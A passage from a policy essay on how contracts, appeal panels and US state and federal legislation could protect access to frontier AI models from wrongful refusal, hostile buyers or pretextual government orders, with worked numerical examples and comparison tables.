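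The conditions protect the public from a dangerous release, but they don't help someone whom OpenAI wrongly refuses. The safety committee can block a model's release, but a rejected applicant can't ask it for access. Anthropic's trust has much the same limitation. Both companies designed their oversight mainly to keep themselves from being too lax.

### Contracts that survive a sale

A contract can give users an enforceable right to access if they are refused. When someone buys all of a company's shares, the company is still bound by its contracts under the new owner. But someone who buys only the weights and servers may not take on those obligations. A hospital's contract should therefore forbid the developer to transfer the model to anyone who won't agree to keep providing the hospital with access.

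The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how long such terms can last. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission and let the board choose its own members. In 2021 the brand announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Seven American states then sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund investments in protest, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever had kept control of the company's finances and operations, and in 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever and later settled.

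A promise Unilever made in 2000 was still causing it serious trouble more than twenty years later. Unilever got around it by using a power the agreement had left it. Fortune quotes a critic who called the arrangement "ill-considered" because the board's members could do great damage to Unilever and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. Anyone designing an independent body for AI access faces the same problem, because the powers that let a board resist a bad owner also let it resist a good one.

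Anthropic's business partners have negotiated much firmer terms than its users have. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in debt notes instead of cash rent for chips. Rijo reports that the interest is normally 9%, but 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". On the full amount, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year, and Broadcom doesn't need to prove that anyone acted in bad faith. The terms for users with special cyber access let Anthropic withdraw that access at its "sole discretion".

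A hospital could ask for a fixed term, a notice period and a set payment if the developer wrongly cuts it off. The developer can still refuse to renew the contract, and the contract may not cover the next model. An American company in bankruptcy can often abandon contracts that it hasn't finished performing. Contracts also usually excuse a company that has to obey a government order.

### Turning promises into law

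A legislature can make a company's promises enforceable but still let the company rewrite them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A new owner could use this provision to drop a commitment.

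Congress could also override such laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its requirements, including reports of serious safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent organisations to verify what developers do. The draft would have restricted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that states could apparently still regulate how people use AI, which might have left them some power over access.

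The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal tests, measures and certified assessors would take years to build. There would be little enforcement in the meantime. ArcaMax quotes a related objection from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who thinks a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

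### A private letter or a judge?

The Commerce Department's letter in June showed how little a government has to prove under existing export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. The Institute for Law & AI used the episode to argue for a law that would deal with national security risks transparently and legitimately. It considered the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best attempt so far, but wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the federal government stronger powers.

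In June, Anthropic proposed letting governments block dangerous AI releases, with only "surgical" limits on state law, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also urged Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

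In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

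The requirement to convince a court would have made the order against Fable and Mythos much harder to issue, and it would bind officials whatever their motives. But it could also leave the state too weak. Suppose that blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 20. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, blocking it is the better choice when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21 ≈ 5%.

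American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. If a judge applied that test to the danger, the government would lose every case where the probability was between 5% and 50%, even though blocking the model would be right. A judge might accept a lower probability, since the bill requires proof of a *risk* and a 10% chance of catastrophe is one. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because officials may have good evidence that a model could help with a terrible attack long before they know of anybody planning one.

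By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. None has become law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements when the first draft came out.

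| Power to stop a model | What it requires of the government | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Letter under existing export law | Telling the company | Officials can keep their evidence secret |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Proof may come too late |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Judging the model dangerous | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
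| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Withholding approval before release | Officials may be able to block a model by delaying |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Judging the model dangerous, with evaluators inside the company | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

A combination of these thresholds seems better to me than any one alone. Officials could stop a model for a short time on fairly weak evidence, but would need much better evidence to keep it stopped. American courts already work this way in urgent disputes. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days.

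A statute would also need to make its own procedure the only way to suspend a hosted model on safety grounds. If Congress required officials to publish their grounds and go before a judge, but left Commerce free to use export law for the same purpose, an official with a weak case would send another letter instead. The June executive order preserved agencies' other powers in this way. A later Congress could still repeal the statute, but it would have to do so in public.

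### A programme built to resist capture

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's share structure sets up a programme like Glasswing and adopts the best of these features. Its charter has a single purpose, to keep advanced hacking abilities from attackers while defenders repair software. Each member gets a one-year contract that binds anyone who acquires the model. If the developer wrongly cuts a member off, it must pay $50 million, and the member can also ask a court to restore access.

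A five-person panel hears appeals within three days and can overrule the developer. Hospitals, software maintainers and security researchers choose its members, and the developer pays for it two years in advance. The panel can see the developer's records and evidence, because outside review is of little use if the reviewers know only what the developer tells them. The developer publishes its decisions without users' names, so people can notice if, for example, most refused applicants compete with it.

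The developer can suspend a user or tighten a filter immediately, but the change lapses after seven days unless the panel confirms it. The restriction itself ends after six months unless the panel finds that attackers still can't get similar abilities elsewhere. An expiry date can become a formality, as with the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which presidents renewed every year for decades. The developer must therefore justify each renewal afresh. The statute governing the programme also lets officials suspend a model for 14 days before they need a judge's approval.

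A hostile buyer can't win control by buying shares on the stock market while the founders hold their special share. Suppose he instead persuades four of the seven to vote with him, and the employees help them overrule the trust. He then cuts off a competitor's security team. The panel orders the company to restore access, but he ignores the order. If excluding the competitor is worth $20 million a month to him and its contract has ten months left, he would pay $50 million to gain $200 million, so the payment alone doesn't stop him. A court order can stop him, because disobeying it could bring fines that grow every day.

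When the contract runs out, he can refuse to renew it or leave the competitor out of the programme for the next model. The contract therefore delays his capture of the programme by up to a year but doesn't prevent it. A right to renew would delay him further, but it would also tie an honest developer to old customers and old terms.

If a chief executive tries to cut off a critic's access, the critic appeals to the panel and probably wins within three days. But if she asks an engineer for a private, unfiltered copy of the model, the panel may never hear about it, because nobody loses access and so nobody complains. The trustees could help to remove her, but they would have to find out first. The legal rules do little except protect an employee who reports her. Stopping her depends on the technical design, such as requiring several signatures to unlock the unfiltered version.

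The developer has to obey an emergency order. Its contracts excuse it for doing so, and the panel can't overrule the government. Even under the new statute, officials who want to shut out a foreign company for commercial reasons can do so for 14 days. After that they need a judge's approval and published grounds, which makes a pretext much harder to maintain. Without the statute, they could keep the company out for as long as they liked, whatever the charter required.

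**A slow widening of purpose.** The developer proposes eight small extensions over two years, from attack software to questions about filters and finally to competitors' research. If the panel has an independent 80% chance of approving each one, all eight pass about 17% of the time. If the developer can resubmit each rejected proposal once with the same odds, each has a 96% chance of passing, and all eight pass about 72% of the time. It would help a lot if the panel refused to hear the same proposal twice in a year and compared each one with the original charter instead of the latest version, but new panel members may think the current rules are normal. This attempt could well succeed in part, though the published decisions would give outsiders a chance to object.

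The table compares these results with a programme that relies on Anthropic's "sole discretion" clause and the law as it stood in December 2026.

| Attempt | "Sole discretion" and existing law | The programme described here |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cuts off a competitor | Succeeds once he controls the company | Fails until the contract ends, then succeeds |
| Chief executive cuts off a critic | Probably succeeds | Fails within days |
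| Chief executive uses the model secretly | Succeeds if her staff cooperate | The same, unless technical safeguards stop her |
| Government issues an order on a pretext | Succeeds | Succeeds for 14 days |
| Staff gradually widen the purpose | Succeeds unless users protest | Succeeds slowly, in part and in public |

### When the rules get in the way

The same rules make it harder to tighten a restriction for a good reason. If the developer discovered on a Friday night that attackers were getting round its filters, needing the panel's approval first would delay a fix by three days. Suppose a real emergency does 10 units of harm a day while the developer waits, and a needless restriction does 2 units a day for the seven days it lasts. Waiting then does 30 units of harm if the emergency is real, and acting first does 14 if it isn't. Acting first is the better rule if at least about a third of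 the emergencies that developers announce are real.

That is why the programme lets the developer act immediately, but the deadline creates another problem. In June, Anthropic needed more than a week to establish how serious Amazon's bypass was. A panel that had to decide on the seventh day, with half the tests unfinished, might reopen a dangerous vulnerability. If the panel could extend the restriction without good evidence, a dishonest developer would ask for an extension every time. One compromise is to allow a single extension on incomplete evidence and then let the restriction lapse, though this would occasionally release something dangerous.

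A narrow purpose can cause just as much trouble. Suppose the developer finds in the fourth month that its hacking model is also unexpectedly good at designing biological viruses. The charter covers only attacks on software, and changing it takes months so that nobody can widen it quietly. The developer would need an exception for sudden threats to life, and a later controller would look for ways to use it.

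An expiry date can also force a developer to choose between breaking its promise and selling a model it considers unsafe. Anthropic might have faced that choice in November 2026, when its filters fell short, if it had signed a binding promise to release each model within six months. A gentler rule would open the model to more vetted defenders at the deadline and delay the public release until the filters are ready, though the developer would still be vetting the defenders.
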